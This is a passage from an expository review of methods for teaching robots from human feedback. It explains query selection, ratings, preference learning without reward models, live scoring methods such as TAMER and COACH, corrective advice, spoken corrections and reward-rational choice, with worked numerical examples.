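When a person can answer only a few hundred questions, the choice of clips matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, then asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The predictions may differ because the answer would be informative, but also because the two clips are nearly the same.

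In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) examined volume removal, a popular alternative that picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. If a robot might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal compares 4.9 with 5.1 because that splits the range in half, but no one can see the difference. They proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question by this measure, and that the method works in practice only because the search tends to miss that question.

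They proposed choosing questions by expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the person's priorities were known

A good question has a high first term, which means software can't predict this person's answer, and a low second term, which means a person with clear priorities would answer with little hesitation.

Suppose the software has narrowed a householder's top priority to either the laptop or keeping the mug upright, with each equally likely. The figures below are made up, and the last three columns are in bits.

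| Question | Expected answers | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if priorities were known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical carries | 50/50 under either priority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A good carry or a dropped mug | 95% choose the good carry under either priority | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| The direct path over the keyboard or the tilted detour | 90% choose the detour if they care about the laptop, 90% the direct path if they care about tilt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

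Only the third question is worth asking. It is also easy to answer, although the formula has no separate term for ease. After each answer, software updates the probability of every candidate set of weights and searches for the next question. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and showed that the robot should stop asking once the penalty for the best remaining question exceeds the information it would provide.

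In their user studies, 15 people judged two simulated tasks and 12 judged a real Fetch robot, a mobile base with an arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each one. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions.

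These experiments relied on a short list of features the researchers chose in advance, like the four for the mug. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık describes later extensions to neural networks and reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency over the methods of the time.

### Ties, rankings and ratings

A simple way to get more from each question is to let people say that two clips are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that a person notices:

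P(prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

The formula for clip 2 is the same with the totals swapped, and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. With δ set to 1, two clips with equal totals get "about equal" 46% of the time, but this falls to 10% if the totals differ by 3. The software can therefore infer from this answer that the totals are close, whereas a forced choice between such clips would be nearly random. In simulations, adding this option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

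Rankings extend comparisons to more than two clips. Putting four carries in order settles six comparisons. There are 24 possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two. The usual model for rankings, Plackett-Luce, applies the Bradley-Terry idea repeatedly, as if the person picked the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. However, the person must keep all four carries in mind. Bıyık describes two alternatives that need only one pair of clips. The person can indicate how strongly they prefer one, or say whether they want more or less of some attribute, such as speed.

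Unlike comparisons and rankings, ratings record how good each attempt is. A person can rate two equally bad carries 1 out of 5, where a comparison would only record that they are equal. But these numbers are difficult to train on. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the simulated teacher's comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, the simulated robots did much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

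*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) avoids this problem by using only the order of the ratings. Its method, R4, takes one trajectory from each rating level, adds up each trajectory's predicted rewards and ranks the totals. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. Suppose a person has rated three carries as good (2), neutral (1) and bad (0), but the reward model ranks the neutral carry first and the good one second. Two of the ranks are then off by one, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. Ranks change in whole-number jumps, which provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses a smooth approximation. R4 allows one "good" carry to score higher than another, whereas an earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, pushes all carries with the same rating towards the same score.

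With simulated teachers, R4 matched or beat that earlier method and three comparison-based methods on six simulated tasks. One of the three was PEBBLE, which was designed to need fewer answers. Each method received the same number of answers, but a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one. Kharyal and colleagues then had eight people give 100 ratings for one or both of two simulated robots. The participants chose their own scales, of 4 to 12 levels, and R4 still learned faster than the earlier rating method. The participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

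Studies disagree on whether ratings are easier to give than comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people found ratings less demanding, while Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Since R4 uses only the order of the ratings, it should tolerate uneven spacing between the levels, but not a scale whose meaning shifts over time.

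### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

In standard RLHF, errors in the reward model carry over into the policy, and researchers have to tune two training procedures. Some newer methods use the same human comparisons but skip the reward model.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from a quantity that many reinforcement learning algorithms already compute. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then continues with its policy. The value of a situation, V(s), is the total it can expect from there. The reward for a single step is the difference between the two:

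r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average V(next situation)

If moving the mug left has a Q-value of 5.0 and the next situation is worth 4.6, then with γ = 1 the reward for the move is 0.4. Hejna and Sadigh put this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that comparisons train the Q-values directly.

They also had to penalise large rewards. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged but raises the Q-values, which can then grow without limit. Without the penalty, the score on one hopping task fell from 74 to 10. With it, the method matched or beat their own version with a separate reward model on six of eight datasets, all of which used simulated robots and real human comparisons. Its results also varied less between training runs.

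*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also removes the Q-values. It questions the assumption that people compare clips by adding up rewards. Suppose the robot earns a point only for setting the mug down in the right place, and neither of two clips gets that far. Both totals are zero, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split. But if the mug moves towards the right place in one clip and away from it in the other, people will prefer the first. *Contrastive Preference Learning* assumes that they judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had tested this idea on people's preferences and found that regret described them better than summed reward.

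Regret has a convenient mathematical property. In a common form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, an action's advantage (how it compares with acting optimally) is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. Hejna and colleagues can therefore replace rewards with the policy's own probabilities:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)), where S = α × sum of γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the clip

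Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action at step t, and α is a constant. In an example with two clips of two actions each, α and γ are both 1. The policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the actions in the preferred clip, which multiply to 0.2, and 0.5 and 0.1 to those in the rejected clip, which multiply to 0.05. The predicted chance of the person's choice is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%, and the loss is 0.22. Training raises the probability of the preferred actions relative to the rejected ones. The method is almost as simple as behaviour cloning, but its data also include examples of what to avoid.

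This contrastive method was tested on six robot-arm tasks with a simulated teacher. When each clip appeared in only one comparison and the policy received exact positions, it beat an approach with a learned reward on five of the six tasks. When the policy received camera images instead, the two performed about equally, but the contrastive method trained in 10.2 hours rather than 16.5. It also consistently outperformed policies cloned from only the best recorded runs, which supports the claim that comparisons can teach a robot to do better than the examples it has seen.

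With 100 or 500 comparisons from real people, the method was clearly ahead on one of four tasks and clearly behind on another. Because there were so few comparisons, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which clip the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This model scores whole clips instead of single steps, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but it still replaces the person's judgment with a learned prediction and can be wrong in similar ways.

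Researchers are still building on the approach, as in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025). The approach is appealing in practice because a robot can learn from recordings without practising. But learning this way omits the fresh comparisons that Christiano and colleagues found so important, unless someone records the new policy and asks people to compare again.

### Judging on real robots

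Christiano and colleagues' robots practised in simulation, where a fall does no damage. The reinforcement learning algorithms that suit simulators need too much practice for a physical arm, so recent work on real robots usually starts with demonstrations and then uses judgments to improve on them.

Peeling vegetables with a knife shows why the second step is worthwhile. People can easily see when a potato is badly peeled, but it is hard to write a formula for that. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy on 50 to 200 remote-controlled demonstrations. An expert then labelled the thickness of the peel every half second and gave each whole stroke an overall quality score. A reward model learned to predict these judgments, and a small additional network learned to correct the first policy's actions by copying the recordings, giving the most weight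 to the highest-scoring moments.

This improved performance by up to 40%, though the comparisons are based on only five trials each. Since the corrections came from existing recordings, the robot was mostly learning to imitate its teacher's better peeling. A single expert did the judging with a fixed scoring guide, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an ordinary cook could teach.

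Long tasks raise a different problem for comparisons, because people can disagree about which attempt is better overall, and one person may not answer consistently. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot serving toast. In one clip it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Torne and colleagues asked people to compare clips separately on each of several qualities, such as speed, hygiene and smoothness. In the toast task, people named the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels. Each judgment took a little over half as long as a single overall comparison, because one viewing of a pair produced several answers.

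The reward model takes the name of a quality and scores a trajectory on it. The policy then trains on all the recorded runs, good and bad, with these scores written into its instruction. When the robot is in use, the instruction specifies high scores. The table shows success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 runs per task and method.

| Training | Setting a table | Serving toast | Folding shorts | Cube into the right bowl | Average |
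|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Cloning, with successful robot runs added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall comparison per pair, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall comparison per pair, several times as many pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate comparisons for each quality | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

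Overall comparisons, the kind Christiano and colleagues used, did hardly better here than cloning. Collecting several times as many made almost no difference, so the problem was apparently the question people were asked rather than the number of answers. Separate comparisons, with 239 to 325 pairs per task, more than doubled the success rate. Three of the four tasks also started from at least 100 demonstrations, so someone still had to show the robot what to do first.

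A simulated test by Torne and colleagues gives the clearest example of a robot going beyond its demonstrations. The demonstrations placed a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. A policy trained on separate scores for speed and choice of peg learned to place the nut on the right peg faster than in any demonstration. Policies trained on overall comparisons took about one and a half times as long.

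Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of human judgments, in some cases to none. In *CoRe* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images and text, chooses between pieces of robot behaviour in a person's place. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and generated the comparisons automatically. These comparisons rank a successful run above a failed one, a run that matches the written instruction above one that does a different task, and a video played forwards above one partly rewound, since rewinding looks like progress being undone. The model also learned to estimate how far along a task is.

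On recordings from unfamiliar scenes, the comparisons raised the agreement between the model's ranking of runs and the correct one from 0.31 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Adding failed runs to the training data raised it to 0.64. When Liang and colleagues used the model as the reward for a real robot arm, the arm's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, and people only had to put the objects back between attempts.

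This could spare a householder most of the work of teaching a robot what counts as finishing a task. But the automatic comparisons only cover whether the robot did what it was instructed to do, so the householder would still have to teach it their personal preferences.

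## The case for reacting: live scores, nudges and spoken corrections

A third view is that non-experts teach best by reacting to a robot as it works. A person who sees a robot carrying a full mug towards their laptop will react without any plan to teach. They may say "careful", nudge the arm upwards or nod once the mug is past. These reactions take little skill with the controls and no separate teaching session, whereas people have to set aside time to answer hundreds of questions about video clips or steer a robot through a hundred demonstrations.

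The drawback is that a reaction is brief and ambiguous. A "no" doesn't specify which movement the person disliked, how bad it was or what the robot should have done instead. Much of the research is therefore about how software should interpret reactions.

### TAMER: predicting the teacher's score

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a method called TAMER, in which the teacher watches and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". Software learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score this teacher would give to action a in situation s. At each step:

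1. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted score.
2. If the teacher has pressed a key, software compares the score with the prediction and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the difference.
3. If the teacher has pressed nothing, Ĥ stays as it is, because they may have looked away or stopped teaching.

The robot explores in response to the teacher's criticism, not at random. Each "bad" lowers the prediction for an action until another action has a higher one. This fails if the teacher doesn't know that a better action exists, and presumably also if they are too polite to press "bad".

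Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER considers only the score for the next action, which amounts to setting γ to 0 in the formula for the return. Knox and Stone argue that the teacher's score already accounts for the action's later consequences. For example, people say "bad" when the mug heads for the keyboard, rather than waiting until the coffee reaches it.

Looking only one action ahead also avoids a problem that arises when teachers praise a lot. Suppose someone presses "good" whenever the mug moves away from the laptop and nothing when it moves back. With γ at 0.9, a robot that moves the mug away and back forever collects 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. A robot that moves it away three times and puts it down collects only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or about 2.7. An algorithm that maximises the sum would therefore keep moving the mug back and forth. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent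 Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which treating feedback as an ordinary reward often produced such "positive reward cycles". TAMER would not move the mug back, because it predicts a lower score for that than for moving it away.

The teacher has more work to do because the algorithm doesn't look far ahead. Knox, Stone and Breazeal point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that the teacher has to indicate the right behaviour in each context, such as turning left at a certain corner. If the algorithm looked further ahead, the teacher could just reward the robot for reaching its destination.

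Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people teaching a program to play Tetris and nineteen teaching a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. They did not tell the teachers how the program learned, and at least a quarter of the teachers on each task could not program a computer. After two practice runs, the Tetris teachers had their programs clearing an average of 66 lines by the third game. One program that learned without a teacher needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best such programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. On the car task, the four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the fifteen with one.

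This evidence about non-experts is encouraging, but it comes from simple simulated tasks. When Knox and colleagues moved TAMER to a wheeled robot called Nexi, Knox did all the teaching himself. He taught it five ways of responding to an object, such as approaching it or keeping a conversational distance. Teaching it to approach took 27 minutes of active teaching, even though the robot could only turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still.

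When sessions failed, it was usually because Knox and the robot perceived the situation differently. For example, the cameras tracking the object sometimes lost it, and Knox kept scoring the robot's response to an object it could no longer locate. An audible alarm solved that problem. A non-expert at home would probably find it harder to work out why their praise was having no effect.

### When the score comes late

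People take time to react, and by then the robot has moved on. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in under 0.2 seconds and spread the credit for each score over the actions before that. Each action's share is the estimated probability that the teacher was responding to it:

error = h − (c₁Ĥ₁ + c₂Ĥ₂ + …)

Here h is the teacher's score, Ĥ₁ and Ĥ₂ are the predicted scores of recent actions, and c₁ and c₂ are their shares of the credit, which add up to 1. For Nexi, Knox and colleagues assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds were equally likely. If a robot acts five times a second, three actions fall in that window and each gets a third of the credit. Two of them may have been fine, but over many scores the bad action should fall in the window more consistently than its neighbours.

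Reaction time is only part of the delay, because people often wait to see what happens. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people taught a program to play the Atari game Bowling. They tended to wait until they could count the fallen pins, two to four seconds after the throw. *Deep TAMER* therefore credited feedback to actions from up to four seconds earlier. A version that gave most of the credit to the last second did worse with another eight teachers.

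The right window of past actions depends on the task, and someone has to choose it in advance. Four seconds suits bowling, but a mug might slip because of a bad grasp twenty seconds earlier. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, a 2012 paper on TAMER, reports that people also sometimes score actions that haven't happened yet, and no window over past actions can capture those scores.

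Deep TAMER replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that works from screen images. Warnell and colleagues kept the number of scores manageable by first training part of the network, without human input, to compress game images. They also stored every score and trained on it repeatedly. Each of the nine teachers played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then taught for fifteen, giving roughly 1,000 scores. All of them trained a program that played at least as well as they did, and six trained one that played better.

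So a learner trained with live scores, like one trained with comparisons, can outperform its teacher. It also needs far less practice, about 18,000 steps in fifteen minutes of Bowling, compared with around 10 million simulated steps for Christiano and colleagues' method. But Bowling has only four actions, and a robot arm that moves continuously in seven dimensions gives a teacher much more to criticise.

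### COACH: praise relative to the robot's usual standard

TAMER works best if teachers give an action the same score throughout training. Knox and Stone already suspected that the scores would change, because teachers would expect more as the robot improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people score the same move differently depending on what the learner did earlier. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, scoring every move on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For the first two rounds, some workers saw a dog that ran straight through the forbidden squares, some saw one that avoided them by a needlessly long route, and some saw one that took the best path. In the third round, every dog took the long route. Workers who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares gave its first step an average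 score of 9.8, while those who had already seen the long route gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the best path gave it −10.8.

The negative averages also suggest that people will criticise a learner that isn't improving. However, the slider required a response to every move and included options labelled as punishments, so people who can choose when to react may be gentler.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score is best understood as an advantage:

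A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is its value minus the value of what the robot currently tends to do in that situation. Suppose carrying the mug over the keyboard is worth 1, a detour with the mug tilted is worth 3, and a detour with it upright is worth 5. For a robot that nearly always crosses the keyboard, the tilted detour has an advantage of about 2 and deserves praise. Once the robot has learned the upright detour, the tilted one has an advantage of about −2 and deserves criticism. The teacher has been consistent, although TAMER would treat the two scores as contradictory.

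Their method is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no model of the teacher's scores and uses each one to change the policy directly:

change in policy = learning rate × score × (direction that makes the action more likely)

Praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. As the robot adopts a good action, the action's advantage falls towards zero, so the teacher can stop praising it.

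With TAMER, weak praise can make a robot abandon a correct behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled TurtleBot to stay still when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw a cylinder. They rewarded staying still with many rapid presses, which added up to a large score. When they showed the robot both objects, it correctly stayed still. They then praised it once for staying, and it moved forward. The single press was smaller than the score TAMER had predicted for staying, so it lowered the prediction until moving forward looked better. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

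The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. The teacher was one of the researchers and could use techniques from animal training. To teach the robot to go to a cylinder, the researcher first taught it to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it there and gave one large reward when it arrived. TAMER learned the simpler behaviours but not the two that built on earlier lessons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft.

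COACH only partly solves the problem of changing scores. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that it settles on a locally optimal policy if people's scores match the advantage, which requires people to judge the robot's current habits accurately. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. They proposed a variant that updates by whole episodes and proved that it converges for all three.

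Another option is to let teachers revise their scores. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) have people score recordings of whole attempts from 0 to 10, with related earlier attempts on screen for reference. This makes it easier for teachers to notice when their standards drift and removes the timing problem, but they have to go back to watching recordings.

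### The other COACH: "more" and "less"

Another method called COACH, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, is a light form of direct teaching. The teacher indicates how to change an action, such as higher or lower, faster or slower, rather than judging whether it was good.

The signal h is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no advice. As *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) sets out the method, the software also keeps a running prediction, H(s), of the advice it will get in each situation. In the simplest case, one piece of advice shifts the action by

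shift = h × e × (|H(s)| + c)

where e is a fixed step size and c is a small constant that prevents the shift from shrinking to nothing. Suppose e is 2 cm and c is 0.1. If the teacher has said "higher" several times as the mug approaches the laptop, H might be 0.8, and the next "higher" raises the mug by 1.8 cm. If they have been alternating between "higher" and "lower", H will be near 0 and the shift only 0.2 cm. The robot thus makes large changes while the advice is consistent and small ones when it is close to what the teacher wants.

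There is no reward to maximise, and *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) notes that the method does not model long-term value either. The original version learns each dimension of the action separately, so the correction "higher" does not change the mug's tilt. This avoids the unintended learning that Losey and colleagues found with physical pushes. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to neural networks and let designers link related dimensions.

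The weak point is the size of the correction. A teacher who says "higher" knows that 2 cm is too low but may not know whether 4 cm or 8 cm is right. The software adds its fixed step and trains the policy on the result as if it were the correct action, an assumption that *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) calls overoptimistic. Repeated advice can make up for a step that is too small, but it works less well when the robot rarely returns to the same situation.

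### Mixing scores and corrections on a real arm

CEILing, the method in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, accepts both scores and corrections, so a teacher who can't fix a problem can still flag it. After ten demonstrations, the robot practises while the teacher holds a gamepad. Each action goes into the training data with a weight q:

- While the robot does well, the teacher does nothing, and q is 1.
- If the robot strays and the teacher can easily fix it, they steer it back. For those actions, q is the number of uncorrected actions in the data divided by the number of corrected ones. If 15% of the actions are corrections, each counts 85/15, or 5.7 times as much as an ordinary action.
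- If the robot strays and the teacher can't easily fix it, they press a button that sets q to 0 until they press it again.

The policy then trains on the loss −q × log π(a | s), which is behaviour cloning with more weight on corrections and zero weight on bad stretches.

Twelve people aged 24 to 32 tried CEILing and other methods on a simulated arm, after five minutes of getting used to the controls. The table gives average success rates after training. All the methods except the one in the last row started from ten demonstrations.

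| Teaching | Closing a microwave | Pressing a button | Lifting a saucepan lid | Unplugging a charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demonstrations only | 78% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Live scores | 81% | 41% | 42% | 32% |
| HG-DAgger | 74% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| Takeovers, keeping all of the robot's own actions | 88% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| CEILing | 92% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| 100 demonstrations | 88% | 80% | 56% | 74% |

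Adding live scores alone to the ten demonstrations improved results by 3 to 16 percentage points. The gain was limited partly because people mistimed the button and let bad actions into the data. But the software used the scores only to decide which of the robot's own actions to copy, and the comparison left out TAMER and MacGlashan's COACH, which also learn from criticism. The result is therefore stronger evidence against filtering by score than against scoring in general.

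Adding the "ignore this" button to takeovers helped most on the two harder tasks. Participants used it when the gripper had twisted into an awkward position, when an object had fallen out of reach, or when they were tired or distracted. It is one of the few features in robot teaching that favour novices, since less skilled teachers used it more and gained more from it.

On a real arm, policies trained with CEILing picked up a cube 98% of the time, compared with 28% for policies cloned from 100 demonstrations. The success rates were 80% and 58% for pulling a plug, 78% and 60% for pushing a box, and 98% and 96% for reaching a target. Each CEILing training run had 100 attempts and took at most 41 minutes, with the teacher steering for 3% to 16% of the robot's steps. The researchers did not test the scores-only version on the real arm because it had performed too poorly in simulation to be safe.

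### Talking to the robot

Bıyık argues that remote control and comparisons are both unnatural ways to teach, because people normally teach by talking or by doing the task themselves while the learner watches.

A spoken remark can also convey more than a comparison. Bıyık's example is telling a robot to cut künefe, a syrup-soaked pastry, into larger slices. The person needs to watch only one attempt instead of two, and their choice to mention slice size suggests that it bothers them and the amount of syrup doesn't. In his group's experiments, learning from such remarks was almost twice as fast, in elapsed time, as learning from comparisons.

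For teaching by doing, the group built HAND, which tracks a person's hand in a single video and searches existing recordings of the robot for similar movements. The robot then trains on those recordings. Filming was about five times faster than recording a demonstration by remote control, and the robot could learn a long task in under four minutes. The method only works if the robot has already done something similar.

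Even a person's silence can be useful. TAMER ignores it, but MILE, another of the group's methods, models a person as someone who takes over when the expected benefit exceeds the effort:

P(takes over) = Φ(value of the person's action − value of the robot's action − effort)

Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If the person's action would be better than the robot's by 2 and the effort is 1, the probability that they take over is 84%. If the two actions are equally good, it is 16%. When someone is watching and leaves the robot alone, the software can infer that the robot's behaviour was probably acceptable. Someone who has left the room doesn't intervene either, so the robot has to detect whether anyone is there.

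Bıyık's argument is based partly on how people teach other people, who already know what a slice is and why coffee shouldn't go on a laptop. Whether talking works as well with a robot depends on how well its software can use what people say.

### What one sentence can fix

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside the models' training. They sorted the instructions on which the models failed into four groups.

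| What went wrong | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | Took the bowl in the middle of the camera image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Picked the wrong object | Took a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Moved too far or too little | Reached the right object but grasped it too shallowly | 23% | 22% |
| Lost track of the steps | Completed the first step and abandoned the second | 5% | 7% |

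Their correction method can only help with the third group. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. On later attempts, the software adds that small movement to the VLA's actions without changing the VLA itself.

In simulation, this rescued 65 of π0.5's 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Only 64 of those 328 failures involved tasks in the third group, where the method could help, so it rescued about half of the failures it could have. The researchers also tested a real arm after moving its base. Giving it one sentence per set of trials raised pick-and-place successes from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30 in each of two settings with familiar objects, and from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes,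 which need several steps, stayed at 0 in 30.

A spoken correction can also do harm if the software uses it every time, because the robot has no way to detect when it applies. On a microwave task, replaying the correction on all 50 attempts rescued 5 of 9 failures but spoiled 8 of 41 successes.

The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, taking 40 to 80 seconds for each on the real arm, and their phrasing was more detailed than a spontaneous "careful". Few people would think to mention the second at which a movement should start. A small vision-language model, given the same videos and used to write the same kind of correction, rescued no failures in up to ten attempts, so the researchers' sense of size and timing was evidently valuable. But the experiment can't show whether an untrained person would have the same sense.

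This particular way of using language limits the corrections to the third group. A person can easily say "the other bowl", which would address many failures in the first two groups, but no small added movement can express it.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, turn remarks into rules that the robot can reuse. A person takes over when the robot is about to fail, steers it out of trouble and explains why, for example by telling it to keep the mug upright when placing it on a plate. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects and writes a cost function:

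cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the advice applies, such as when the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The correction cost rises as the mug tilts, the task cost keeps the robot from neglecting the job, and λ sets the balance between them. Software checks the rule by using it to score the recording. The score should be higher just before the takeover than during it, and if it isn't, the software prompts the model to revise the rule. In later runs, the VLA proposes several movements whenever the rule applies, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

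The gate handles advice that applies only sometimes. After one correction about a coffee machine's steam handle, the resulting rule prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes where the researchers steered the robot towards it. Across three real tasks, with three to six corrections for each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. On a simulated coffee task, it succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. HG-DAgger succeeded 28% of the time, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it received the same number of corrections or three times as many.

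A remark alone is not enough here, because the robot needs the takeover as evidence of what the person meant. The rules also cover only positions and movements, so they cannot express a request to hold the glass more gently. If none of the VLA's proposed movements would avoid the failure, the robot has no better option to choose, however clearly the person has explained the problem.

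## The case for combining kinds of input

Bahety and colleagues' robot learned from both a person's takeover and the remark explaining it. Some researchers think most robot teaching should combine inputs in this way. They see no need to choose between showing and judging, because both give evidence about what the person wants. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. The person guides the arm through the job once, pushes it when it holds the leg at the wrong angle, and later ranks its attempts. The demonstration gives the outline of the task, the push corrects a detail, and the ranking shows which attempts went wrong.

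### Every input as a choice

To learn from all of these together, software has to put them in the same terms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a way to do this in 2020, which they named reward-rational choice. They treat everything a teacher does as picking one option from a set, so the options the teacher passed over are evidence too. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this framework, in which

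P(teacher picks c) = exp(β × R(c)) / sum of exp(β × R(c′)) over every option c′

R(c) is the total reward, under a given set of weights, of the trajectory that option c stands for. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the teacher picks the option with the highest reward. The teacher picks at random when β is 0 and almost always picks that option when β is large.

The kinds of input differ in what the options are:

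- **Comparison.** The options are the two clips, so P(clip 1) = exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with β added.
- **Push on the arm.** The options are the robot's own path and the path after the push, so P(push) = exp(βR_pushed) / (exp(βR_pushed) + exp(βR_robot)).
- **Demonstration.** The options are all the trajectories the person could have produced, so P(demonstration) = exp(βR_demo) / sum of exp(βR) over all of them.

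Even a person who presses an emergency stop is choosing a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is over the one it was about to follow.

The two paths for the mug show how evidence from different kinds of input combines. For someone who cares equally about the laptop and uprightness, the direct path scored 1.1 and the detour 1.5. For someone with an old laptop, the direct path scored 1.02 and the detour 0.86. Suppose the robot considers these two sets of weights equally likely, and β is 5. If the person picks the detour in a comparison, that choice has a probability of 88% under the first set and 31% under the second, so the robot's belief in the first set rises to 74%. A push that turns the direct path into the detour is a choice between the same two options, so by itself it also gives 74%.

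A demonstration of the detour is stronger evidence because the person passed over other paths too. With one more option, an upright path across the laptop's corner that scores 0.3 for laptop distance, the belief rises to 80%. If the person demonstrates the detour and later prefers it to the direct path in a comparison, the software multiplies the probabilities and reaches 92%. Multiplying them assumes that the two choices are independent given the person's weights, which may not hold if the person picks the detour the second time mainly to be consistent with the first.

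Larian and colleagues worked out how far each kind of input can narrow down the reward. In a small grid world with five inputs of one kind, demonstrations narrowed it most because each one rules out many sets of reward weights. With unlimited inputs, comparisons narrowed it most because a person can compare any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points, whereas a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same start. These results assume a teacher who never makes a mistake, but they suggest that a robot should begin with demonstrations and move on to comparisons.

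### Pushes as evidence about the reward

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, software can learn from a push with a simple update:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the pushed path − features of the robot's path)

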